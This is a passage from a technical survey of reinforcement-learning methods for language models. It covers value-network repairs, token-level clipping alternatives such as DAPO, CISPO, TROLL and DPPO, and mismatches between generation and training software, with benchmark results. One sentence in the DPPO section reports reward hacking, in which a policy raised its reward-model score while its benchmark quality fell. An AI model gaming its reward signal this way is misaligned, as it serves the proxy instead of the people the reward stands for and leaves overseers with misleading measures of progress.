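Yuan and colleagues call their repaired version Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Before reinforcement learning, they freeze the policy, let it generate responses, and train the value network to predict the final rewards. The network's loss falls quickly at first, which they interpret as adjustment to the range of the rewards, and then slowly, as the network learns which tokens help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, models whose value networks had been pretrained for 50 steps scored 20.6 percent on AIME, compared with 30.1 percent for 100 steps and 25.1 percent for 150. The researchers suspect that longer pretraining leads to overfitting.

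During reinforcement learning, VC-PPO uses λ = 1 for the value network's targets and keeps 0.95 for the policy's advantages. The value network can average out noisy targets over many examples, but noise in the advantages directly disturbs the policy's updates. Schulman and colleagues had also used separate settings for their robots in 2015, before ppo2 merged them.

The table shows AIME scores with a context of 8,000 tokens, the limit for the prompt and response together.

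| Method | λ for value network | λ for policy | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

Yuan and colleagues summarise their result as an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0 percent, but the higher score comes from a run with a 16,000-token context. GRPO reached 38.9 percent in that setting. On science questions and programming problems, VC-PPO and GRPO performed about equally well.

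In the ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, VC-PPO without separate λs also scored 29.4 percent. This suggests that the run used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, it shows that the policy benefits from a lower λ, but not that the value network needs a higher one. Yuan and colleagues write that removing value pretraining also lowered performance notably, but they give no score for that run.

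Yuan and colleagues also argue that using two λs adds no bias to the policy gradient. GAE does work with any value network, regardless of which λ produced its targets, but errors in the network's predictions for later states bias the gradient whenever the policy's λ is below 1. Pretraining reduces this bias by making those errors smaller.

### A λ that depends on length

A month later, an overlapping ByteDance team filled the gap in the ablations. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response:

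$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − λ). The formula sets this sum to αl, or 5 percent of the response's length, so that GAE gives more weight to tokens further ahead in longer responses.

| Response length in tokens | λ | Distance at which the weight falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 | 7 tokens |
| 400 | 0.95 | 14 tokens |
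| 2,000 | 0.99 | 69 tokens |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 346 tokens |

At any of these lengths, the final reward's direct weight for the first token is still only about one or two billionths, so credit for early reasoning depends on the value network. A longer response only has a proportionally longer stretch at the end where the final reward counts directly.

VAPO reached 60 percent on AIME 2024 with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and three runs all peaked at 60 to 61 percent. The next table shows the score after removing each of VAPO's seven changes to PPO.

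| Change removed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Value pretraining | 11% |
| Separate λs | 33% |
| Length-dependent λ | 45% |
| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46% |
| Equal weight for all tokens in the loss | 53% |
| Additional imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| Several responses per prompt | 55% |

Without value pretraining, the model collapsed as it did under ordinary PPO and began to answer without reasoning. This is the best evidence that the value network's starting point was the main problem. The drop to 33 percent supports using separate λs, and Yue and colleagues attribute it to the fading of the final reward. The drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the full score. The changes therefore depend on one another, and no single drop measures what a change would contribute alone.

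### Setting λ to 1 for everything

Hu and colleagues found a simpler solution for Open-Reasoner-Zero, setting both γ and λ to 1. The final reward then reaches every token at full weight, and errors in the value network cannot bias the policy gradient. They also used no reward model. Their value network started as a copy of the pretrained language model with a randomly initialized output layer. They trained it for 12 gradient steps for each step of the policy, at five times the policy's learning rate.

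With λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. With λ = 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response lengths became unstable. Setting γ below 1 made responses shorter and limited improvement, because discounting reduces the reward for a correct answer that comes later. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 percent on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's model, trained with GRPO from the same Qwen model, scored 47.0 percent.

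This seems to contradict VC-PPO, where using λ = 1 for the policy lowered the score by about 12 points. One likely reason for the difference is the quality of the value network. Yuan and colleagues had pretrained theirs, so they could use a lower λ to reduce noise without adding much bias. Hu and colleagues started with an untrained output layer, and a lower λ would have passed its errors on to the policy. They also averaged each policy step over 8,192 responses (64 for each of 128 problems), which reduced the effect of the extra noise from λ = 1. Neither paper tests these explanations.

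### Pretraining a value model instead of a reward model

In RLHF, a value network learns from a reward model that was trained on a fixed set of human judgements. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this intermediate step adds no information. Its method, decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO), trains a value model directly on the preference data and then freezes it. PPO's clipped objective uses the frozen model's estimates as advantages, so policy training needs neither a reward model nor updates to a value network.

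The value model learns to match its prediction at each token to its prediction at the next, with the human score as the target at the end. Its input also includes sample questions and answers from the policy, because the value of a half-finished response depends on how well the policy can complete it, including whether it can recover from a poor start.

The table compares DVPO with other methods on two chat benchmarks, starting from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

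| Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 34.4 |
| ReMax | 30.8 | 36.0 |
| GRPO | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| PPO | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| DVPO | 39.2 | 42.6 |

When training instead started from a base version of the same model, DVPO beat PPO by only 0.1 points on Arena-Hard and 0.2 on AlpacaEval 2. The clearer benefit is efficiency, since DVPO used 30 to 40 percent less GPU memory and 30 to 45 percent less training time. On held-out preference data, the frozen model was 68.1 percent accurate, compared with 60.6 percent for the value network PPO trained.

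Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that training a value model directly is equivalent to the usual two stages. But the proof assumes that both methods produce accurate values for the current policy, which is difficult to achieve. They acknowledge that a frozen value model may fail when the policy changes a lot. Reasoning training can cause such a change, but they tested DVPO on chat preferences, not on long reasoning.

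### Value networks that reason before predicting

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) argues for a different explanation of inaccurate values. Predicting the outcome of a half-finished solution may take more computation than an ordinary value network can do in a single reading of the text. The number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Theorists have constructed tasks whose values no such network can compute if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this limit, because every written token adds more steps. However, the theory does not prove that mathematics problems are among the tasks that exceed the limit.

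In one experiment, researchers trained value networks with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed 8-billion-parameter Qwen model would succeed from a given point, using ten random seeds for each size. Large ordinary networks were hardly more accurate than small ones, and results varied widely between seeds. Networks that reasoned before predicting were more accurate at every size and improved as they grew.

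The method, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), divides a response into segments of about 120 tokens. For each segment, a second language model reads the problem and the partial solution, reasons for about 300 tokens, and gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. The software divides this by 10 to get the value v̂. During training, the second model earns a reward of

$$1 - (r - \hat{v})^2$$

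where r is 1 if the response turned out correct and 0 if not. This rewards honest probabilities. If a partial solution leads to success 60 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.40 for a prediction of 1.

The prompt also gives the policy's size and recent success rate. Even GPT-5, which generated example reasoning for the first stage of training, predicted poorly without training on the policy's own results. Its mean squared error was 0.129 when the prompt included the policy's size and success rate and 0.164 when it didn't, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter model. These results support the view that a value model needs information about the policy it evaluates, and give some reason to doubt that DVPO's frozen model would work for long reasoning.

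GenAC's model is also better at comparing possible next segments. It picked the best of eight 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary value network and 12.5 percent by chance.

GenAC does not use its value predictions to isolate mistakes as precisely as it could. In one example, the predicted chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1 after the policy wrongly dismisses a valid solution. GenAC uses λ = 1, so a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted before it. If the response fails, the mistake gets an advantage of −0.6, but so does any correct work just before it that has the same predicted value. The text after the mistake gets only −0.1. VinePPO instead uses the change in value across each step, which singles out the mistake.

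### Value networks against group averages

Several groups have now compared repaired value networks with GRPO or DAPO, both of which use group averages.

| Source | Model and test | Group average | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen 32B, AIME | GRPO 38.9% | VC-PPO 48.8% |
| *VAPO* | Qwen 32B, AIME 2024 | DAPO 50% | VAPO 60% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen 32B, AIME 2024 | GRPO (DeepSeek) 47.0% | PPO 48.1% |
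| Shan and colleagues | Qwen 8B, average of six mathematics tests | GRPO 50.0% | VC-PPO 50.9%, GenAC 51.9% |

The ten-point leads in the first two rows are hard to attribute to the value network alone. With the same Qwen model, GRPO scored 38.9 percent in Yuan and colleagues' runs and 47 percent in DeepSeek's, while DAPO reached 50 percent. VC-PPO therefore easily beat Yuan and colleagues' version of GRPO but lost to DAPO, which also uses group averages.

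VAPO is easier to compare with DAPO because it uses DAPO's clipping limits and equal weighting of tokens, and both sample several responses per prompt. But VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct responses. Without this addition, it scored 54 percent, 4 points above DAPO. With a fixed λ of 0.95 for the policy, VAPO scored 45 percent, below DAPO. A value network can evidently do better than a group average, but only with careful tuning.

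*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, December 2025) compared the three methods on a much smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Lian trained it on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and tested it on four other benchmarks. GRPO was slightly ahead on three and PPO on one, with differences of at most 1.1 points. DAPO, without its rule of skipping uniform groups, matched or beat both on every benchmark. These results provide little evidence about value networks in long reasoning, because the algorithms also differed in how they averaged the loss and where they applied the KL penalty, and the tests limited responses to 2,048 tokens.

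Shan and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison, because their methods differed only in how they estimated advantages. Over three runs each, GRPO's averages ranged from 49.5 to 50.2 percent and VC-PPO's from 50.4 to 51.2. GenAC's score comes from a single run, and most of its lead over GRPO comes from two of the six tests. Shan and colleagues list λ = 1 for the policy, the worst choice in Yuan and colleagues' tests, so the comparison may understate VC-PPO's performance.

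All methods were trained for 200 steps, but the amount of computation per step differed. Shan and colleagues estimate that VC-PPO needed about 2.1 times as much total computation as GRPO, and GenAC about 4.5 times as much. VinePPO would have needed nearly eight times as much. With equal computation, GRPO could train for longer or sample more responses per problem, which might erase a lead of one or two points. Shan and colleagues reply that GenAC kept improving after the other methods had levelled off, and that evaluating fewer, longer segments would reduce the computation it needs.

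Shan and colleagues write that, as of 2026, methods in the style of PPO "have fallen out of favor" because accurate value networks are difficult and expensive to train. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) fits this pattern, as it uses DAPO's objective, which needs no value network. PPO software has still adopted one of the repairs, a separate λ for the value network, which NVIDIA's guide includes as an option. Shan and colleagues expect precise credit to matter more for long conversations and for agents that take many actions before receiving a reward, but they tested GenAC only on mathematics, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

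## 2025 to 2026: Clipping the probability ratio of single tokens

Group averages and repaired value networks change how the advantage is estimated, but most methods still put it into PPO's clipped objective. Clipping had no effect when DeepSeek took one gradient step per batch in 2024, and little when Ahmadian and colleagues took two. Reasoning training often takes 8 or 16 steps per batch, because long responses take a lot of compute to generate. The policy can then change enough between the first step and the last for the clipping rule to affect training.

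*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the probability ratio is the wrong quantity to limit in a language model. In its example, one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. PPO clips this token because its ratio is 100, although only about 1 percent of the total probability has moved. Another token in the same state falls from 0.99 to 0.80, which gives a ratio of 0.81. That is just inside the usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2, so PPO keeps lowering its probability even though 19 percent of the total has moved.

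A robot's torques rarely cause this problem. If the bell curve for one torque keeps its width and its centre moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, 95 percent of the sampled torques have ratios between 0.82 and 1.21. A ratio limit therefore allows about the same movement in every state. Token probabilities can differ by a factor of 10,000 within a single state, so the same limit is very strict for some tokens and loose for others.

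### The ratio as a one-sample estimate

The total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the changes in probability over all tokens. Multiplying and dividing each change by the old probability turns the sum into an average over the old policy's samples:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\left|\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)} - 1\right| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[|r - 1|\big]$$

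PPO looks at the ratio r for the one token it sampled, which amounts to estimating this average from a single sample.

In the example, the old policy gives all other tokens a combined probability of 0.0099, and the new one gives them 0.19. If those tokens all grow in proportion, the distance is half the sum of the changes for the common token (0.19), the rare token (0.0099) and the other tokens (0.1801), which is 0.19. Sampling the common token gives an estimate of 0.096, and sampling the rare token gives 49.5, although the distance can never exceed 1. PPO's ε of 0.2 corresponds to a limit of 0.1 on the estimate. In 99 samples out of 100, the estimate is just below this limit while the true distance is nearly twice the limit.

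### A trust-region bound for text

The guarantee behind TRPO also needs a new form for text. With total variation distance, the original version is

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L - \frac{2\gamma\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\max}^2$$

where L is the improvement estimated from the old policy's samples, ξ is the size of the largest advantage and D_max is the largest distance in any state. Language-model training normally uses γ = 1, which makes the denominator zero. For responses of up to T tokens, Qi and colleagues prove

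$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L' - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

where ξ is now the size of the largest reward. L′ adds up the effects of changing each token as if the old policy wrote everything after it. The new policy actually writes the rest, so the error from token t is at most 4ξD²_max for each of the T − t tokens that follow. Adding up T − t over the whole response gives T(T − 1)/2, hence the factor in the bound.

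Response length T has the same role here as 1/(1 − γ) has for robots. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, both penalties have a factor of 19,800. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the factor is about 200 million, and the penalty stays below the largest reward only if D_max is under 0.00007. The penalty in the paper's second bound grows only linearly with length, because it is 4ξ times the expected sum of the distances over all tokens. Keeping that penalty below the largest reward for 10,000 tokens would still require an average distance below 0.000025.

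In practice, Qi and colleagues intervene only when the distance for a token exceeds 0.15 or 0.2, more than 2,000 times the limit the first bound would require. TRPO's theoretical penalty was also too cautious. The new bounds give a reason to limit the distance between distributions, but they don't support any particular limit.

### DAPO

The earliest fix, in *DAPO*, changed one number. ByteDance and Tsinghua University had trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, and it scored only 30 percent on AIME 2024, compared with the 47 percent DeepSeek reported for the same starting model. *DAPO* describes the changes that closed the gap. The team also released its code and 17,000 problems, rewritten where necessary so that every answer is a whole number.

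One of DAPO's changes, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit on the ratio from the usual 1.2 to 1.28. The usual limit holds back actions that start with a low probability, as Wang and colleagues had objected in 2019. It doesn't restrict increases for a token at 0.9, because 1.2 times 0.9 is 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. The tokens that reached the upper limit in training had an average probability below 0.2. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.8, since loosening it could push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. Even the higher limit allows only a small increase per batch. If each batch moved a token exactly to the limit, its probability would take 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

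DAPO's other changes affect which responses count and how much. It replaces groups whose responses all earn the same reward by sampling more problems until the batch is full, and it gives every token equal weight in the loss. To avoid penalizing sound reasoning that the length limit cut off, DAPO first ignored truncated responses, then added a gradual length penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens and reaches 1 at 20,480.

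The team sampled 16 responses to each of 512 problems and took 16 gradient steps on them. The table shows the AIME score after each added change, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring truncated responses | 36% |
| + higher upper limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + skipping uniform groups | 50% |

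Raising the limit added 2 points and skipping uniform groups added 8, though the gains might have been different if the changes had been added in another order. In the later VAPO recipe, restoring the old limit lowered the score by 14 points, so the effect of raising it depends heavily on the rest of the system.

### CISPO

The company MiniMax found that a higher limit was not enough for its model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the pretrained model rarely produced words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often begin a new line of reasoning. After the first gradient step on a batch, the ratios of these words tended to be so high that clipping removed them from the remaining steps. MiniMax ran 16 rounds of updates per batch, so clipping discarded most of the training signal for these words.

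MiniMax's alternative, clipped importance-sampling policy optimization (CISPO), never drops a token. In PPO, an unclipped token contributes its ratio times its advantage times the gradient of its log probability, and a clipped one contributes nothing. CISPO caps the ratio instead and treats the capped value as a fixed weight:

$$\min(r,\,c)\;\hat{A}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s)$$

With a cap c of 3, the rare token with a ratio of 100 would get a weight of 3 instead of 0. MiniMax set no lower bound, so a token whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its old value gets a weight of 0.1. Lambert describes the cap as a trade-off that makes the gradient slightly biased but less noisy. The cap does not stop a token's probability from moving further.

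MiniMax tested CISPO on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DAPO's data. CISPO scored higher on AIME 2024 than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of training steps, and matched DAPO's score in half as many. The company kept the method for its next generation of models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

### BAPO

Tokens from failed responses usually outnumber those from successful ones, because a model fails often early in training and writes longer responses to problems it finds hard. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that these tokens dominated the policy's updates. Raising the upper clipping limit improved performance, but loosening the lower one, so that more of the unlikely tokens from failed responses counted, reduced it.

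Balanced policy optimization with adaptive clipping (BAPO) chooses both clipping limits anew for every update. It starts with an interval of 0.6 to 1.2 and measures the share of the loss that comes from tokens with a positive advantage. If the share is below 40 percent, it raises the upper limit in steps of 0.05, to at most 3. If the share is still too low, it raises the lower limit in steps of 0.02, to at most 0.9, which clips more of the tokens from failed responses.

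The table shows results for two Qwen models that the team had already fine-tuned on examples, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 66.9% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| 7 billion, AIME 2025 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 84.4% | 84.6% | 87.1% |
| 32 billion, AIME 2025 | 78.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |

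BAPO's lead over GRPO is consistent but amounts to at most one problem out of 30. BAPO still limits probability ratios, so even with the upper limit at its maximum of 3, a token with probability 0.0001 can rise only to 0.0003.

### TROLL

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025), short for trust region optimization for large language models, returned to the KL limit of TRPO but applied it separately to every token position. If the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over next tokens exceeds the limit, TROLL replaces the new distribution with the closest one that satisfies it. To compute this replacement, TROLL takes a weighted average of the old and new log probabilities, then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1.

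Suppose there are two tokens, the limit is 0.038 nats, and training has lowered the first token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80. The KL divergence from the old policy is 0.43. Averaging the old and new log probabilities with equal weight brings the first token back to 0.952 and the divergence down to the limit. The software can differentiate through this calculation, so the token still contributes to the gradient. An extra term in the objective pulls the model's own output towards the projected distribution.

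Projecting all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary of a Qwen3 model would take too much memory. TROLL keeps at most 64 per position, and 5 to 10 are usually enough to cover 99.999 percent of the probability.

The table compares TROLL with ordinary clipping for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The first test uses held-out problems from DAPO's dataset, and the second combines seven other sets of mathematics problems.

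| Training method | Held-out, clipping | Held-out, TROLL | Other tests, clipping | Other tests, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |

The gains are large for PPO and small for the other two methods, especially on the less familiar problems. TROLL also kept GSPO, which clips the ratio of whole responses, from collapsing. Becker and colleagues found that projection and clipping affected roughly the same number of tokens, so TROLL's advantage does not come simply from restraining more tokens. They tested TROLL on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

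They also ran one of the few outside tests of BAPO, which did slightly better than ordinary clipping and clearly worse than TROLL.

### A quadratic penalty

Both TROLL and CISPO avoid the zero gradient of a clipped token. Xie and colleagues had already proposed a simpler way to do this for simulated robots and games, and Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, carried it over to text as CFPO. The objective for one token is

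$$r\hat{A} - \frac{|\hat{A}|}{2\epsilon}(r-1)^2$$

The objective's derivative is zero at r = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at r = 1 − ε for a negative one, the same ratios at which PPO starts clipping. With an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, the derivative is 0.5 at a ratio of 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −1.5 at 1.5. The gradient therefore weakens as the ratio approaches the limit and reverses beyond it.

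Çağatan and colleagues trained 80 Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, varying the number of passes over each batch. In one series, which started from pretrained models, GRPO collapsed at 8 passes for the two smaller sizes and at 16 for the largest. CFPO remained stable at 8 passes for every size and at 16 for one. Where both methods were stable, their models solved about the same number of competition problems, but the CFPO models did worse on the grade-school problems of GSM8K at two sizes, partly because they more often left answers unfinished or switched to another language.

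The benefit was clearer in RLHF. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with clipping and leave-one-out baselines lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 59.6 to 47.0. With CFPO's quadratic penalty, the score fell only to 55.6. CFPO also scored higher on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark after a correction for length, 11.3 against 7.3, but clipping scored slightly higher without the correction.

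*OR Else* (2026) disputes part of the reasoning behind such methods. It points out that PPO's zero gradient is intentional and argues that the abrupt change at the limit is the feature to study. A smooth penalty on the ratio also makes the problem of rare tokens worse. For the token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, CFPO's penalty multiplies the usual gradient by 1 − 99/0.2 = −494, which strongly reverses the update even though the probability has moved by only about one percentage point.

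### DPPO

Like PPO, Qi and colleagues' divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) either keeps or blocks each token's gradient, but it uses a different test. It blocks the gradient if the update would push the policy further from the old one and the divergence between the two already exceeds a threshold δ. The simplest version treats each step as a choice between the sampled token and everything else. The total variation distance is then the change in the sampled token's probability, which takes almost no computation. A second version uses the KL divergence for the same two outcomes. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens separately brought no significant improvement.

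The next table applies several rules to the two tokens from the beginning of this section, assuming the rising token has a positive advantage and the falling token has a negative one.

| Rule | 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ratio 0.8 to 1.2 | Blocks | Keeps pushing |
| DAPO, ratio 0.8 to 1.28 | Blocks | Keeps pushing |
| CISPO | Keeps pushing, with capped weight | Keeps pushing |
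| DPPO, total variation limit 0.15 | Keeps pushing | Blocks |
| DPPO, total variation limit 0.2 | Keeps pushing | Keeps pushing |
| DPPO, KL limit 0.05 | Keeps pushing | Blocks |

Most of the large experiments with total variation used a limit of 0.2, which does not block the second token. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a formula. Limiting the change in probability to δ is the same as limiting the ratio's distance from 1 to δ divided by the old probability. Since no probability exceeds 1, a δ of 0.2 never gives a narrower interval than 0.8 to 1.2. This version of DPPO therefore only loosens PPO's standard rule, especially for rare tokens, while the KL version also tightens it for common ones.

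A smaller experiment suggests that the loosening matters. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using GRPO with DAPO's limits, then removed both limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. The reward rose substantially faster, and removing both limits worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper limit brought little improvement, although this is the limit that DAPO loosens. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but the reward later fell as the policy's outputs became less varied, which fits BAPO's results.

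### Which updates cause a collapse

To study stability, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least occasionally, so a sound method should approach a score of 100 percent. CISPO and a version with no limits eventually collapsed, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. The team then looked for the weakest rule that would prevent the collapse and found it was enough to block tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These tokens made up at most 0.5 percent of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent the collapse.

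This is strong evidence against having no limit, but weaker evidence against PPO's limit. Any token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so PPO's clipping would block it too.

The largest experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 3 of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Qi and colleagues trained this model in four configurations and a conventional 8-billion-parameter model in a fifth, using about 13,000 of DAPO's problems. In the main runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 256 problems and took eight gradient steps. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with the higher upper limit in all five settings and reached higher final AIME scores. CISPO collapsed completely in one setting that started from the pretrained 30-billion-parameter model, and GRPO collapsed in another that started from the version already trained to reason.

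DPPO also worked with a reward model. By step 150, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had improved its length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 59.4 percent to 77.1 with GRPO and 80.9 with DPPO. By step 450, the reward model's score for DPPO had risen from 51 to 70, but AlpacaEval scores had fallen, so better control of each update did not prevent reward hacking.

### The case for the simpler fixes

Qi and colleagues agree with the DAPO and CISPO papers that rare but useful tokens are being lost, but argue that neither method addresses the cause, which is that one token's ratio is a poor measure of how much the whole distribution has changed. DAPO moves the clipping limit slightly, by the same amount for every token, and CISPO keeps updating the policy however far it has already moved.

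CISPO has a good record outside Qi and colleagues' experiments, however. MiniMax has used it for two generations of large models. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO levelled off at a higher performance than other recent algorithms. Differences in software may help explain why CISPO collapsed in Qi and colleagues' tests. MiniMax had first reduced the numerical mismatch between the programs that generate responses and those that train the model, which makes ratios unreliable even before the first update.

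Yao and colleagues replace DPPO's on-off rule with a quadratic penalty on the change in probability. For the rare token, this penalty multiplies the gradient by 0.95 (with δ = 0.2), whereas CFPO's multiplied it by −494. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object to using one threshold for the whole response, as DPPO does, because an early change affects all the text that follows and a late one affects hardly any. The factor T − t in the bound reflects this difference. Their method sets stricter limits on early tokens, and tightens the limits on later tokens when the policy has already changed a lot on earlier ones. It had the best average AIME scores in their tests.

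Both papers share authors with DPPO, so they don't independently confirm that limiting divergence works better. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026), from another group, trained Qwen models on GSM8K with PPO and found that its own clipping rule beat those of PPO, DAPO and a third method, but it did not test DPPO's rule.

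## 2025 to 2026: Samples that do not come from the policy being trained

All these clipping rules assume that the old policy's probability for each sampled token is known. This was a safe assumption in robot control, because the same small network produced the torques and was later used to compute the gradients. The probabilities recorded during sampling were therefore those of the old policy, and every ratio was exactly 1 at the first gradient step.

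Language-model training usually uses one program, such as vLLM, to generate text quickly and another, such as FSDP, to compute gradients. Both load the same weights but do the arithmetic in a different order. *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains that, because computers round their results, this makes the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities. Dropout caused a similar mismatch in early RLHF, but programmers could fix that by switching dropout off.

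Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two programs on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. Such extremes are rare. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also reports differences of up to 1.0, but the average difference in a batch was small. Yao and colleagues suspected that vLLM was the cause, so they changed it to return the probabilities it had sampled from and to compute its last layer more precisely. These changes reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

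### Truncated importance sampling

Common training software hides the mismatch by recomputing the old probabilities with the training program and using them in PPO's ratio. Every ratio therefore starts at 1, even though a different program generated the text.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.40 in the generation program and 0.20 in the training program. It turns up in the samples twice as often as the training program's policy would choose it, so it has twice the influence it should. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying the token's gradient by 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5. But if the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.5, the weight is 500, and one token can dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) therefore caps the weight:

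$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(a|s)},\,C\right)\times\text{PPO's gradient for the token}$$

Here μ is the policy as the generation program computes it, π is the policy as the training program computes it, and C is the cap.

In *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared truncated importance sampling (TIS) with three alternatives on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and only TIS worked consistently. Recomputing the old probabilities without a correction could make entropy collapse. Putting the generation program's probability into PPO's own ratio made PPO clip tokens before the policy had changed. Importance weights without a cap made the gradient too noisy.

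TIS also improved training of the 32-billion-parameter model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for which the two programs differed less, it did not always help but did no harm. TIS also made it possible to generate faster by using 8-bit integers, which matters because generation took about 70 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's training time. With TIS, 8-bit generation worked as well as 16-bit generation, and better than 16-bit generation without TIS.

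### A more precise number format

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced the mismatch to BF16, the usual number format for training language models. BF16 and the older FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. For example, the next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, compared with 1.0010 for FP16. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

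The team compared the two formats on the 1,460 problems later used to test DPPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved each of these problems in 20 to 80 percent of attempts. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73 percent in one software framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. Adding TIS raised the peaks to 82 and 88 percent but did not prevent the collapse. A stricter correction, which weighted whole responses and discarded those with a weight above 3, was stable but slow and reached 95 percent. With FP16, accuracy reached 99 percent, and even a basic policy gradient with uncapped weights beat every BF16 method.

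Another disadvantage of corrections such as TIS is that they improve the policy as the training program computes it, but users receive text from the generation program. This may be why the best BF16 method scored 34 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 39 percent for FP16. The corrections also need an extra pass through the model, which adds about 25 percent to the computation needed for training.

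FP16 is no slower than BF16, but it cannot represent numbers above about 65,500, and very small gradients round to zero unless the software scales them up first. Qi and colleagues think overflow could cause difficulties in extremely large models. They also tried training in BF16 while generating text with 32-bit numbers. This was stable too, but generation took nearly three times as long.

### Why exact correction is hard

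TIS corrects for the choice of each token but not for the preceding text, which the generation program also wrote. An exact correction would weight the whole response by the product of its token ratios. Over 1,000 tokens, that product is about 21,000 if every ratio is 1.01 and 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.99, so one response could outweigh all the others in a batch. In practice, the differences go in both directions and partly cancel. If each ratio is randomly 1 percent too high or too low, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 after 1,000 tokens and 2.7 after 10,000.

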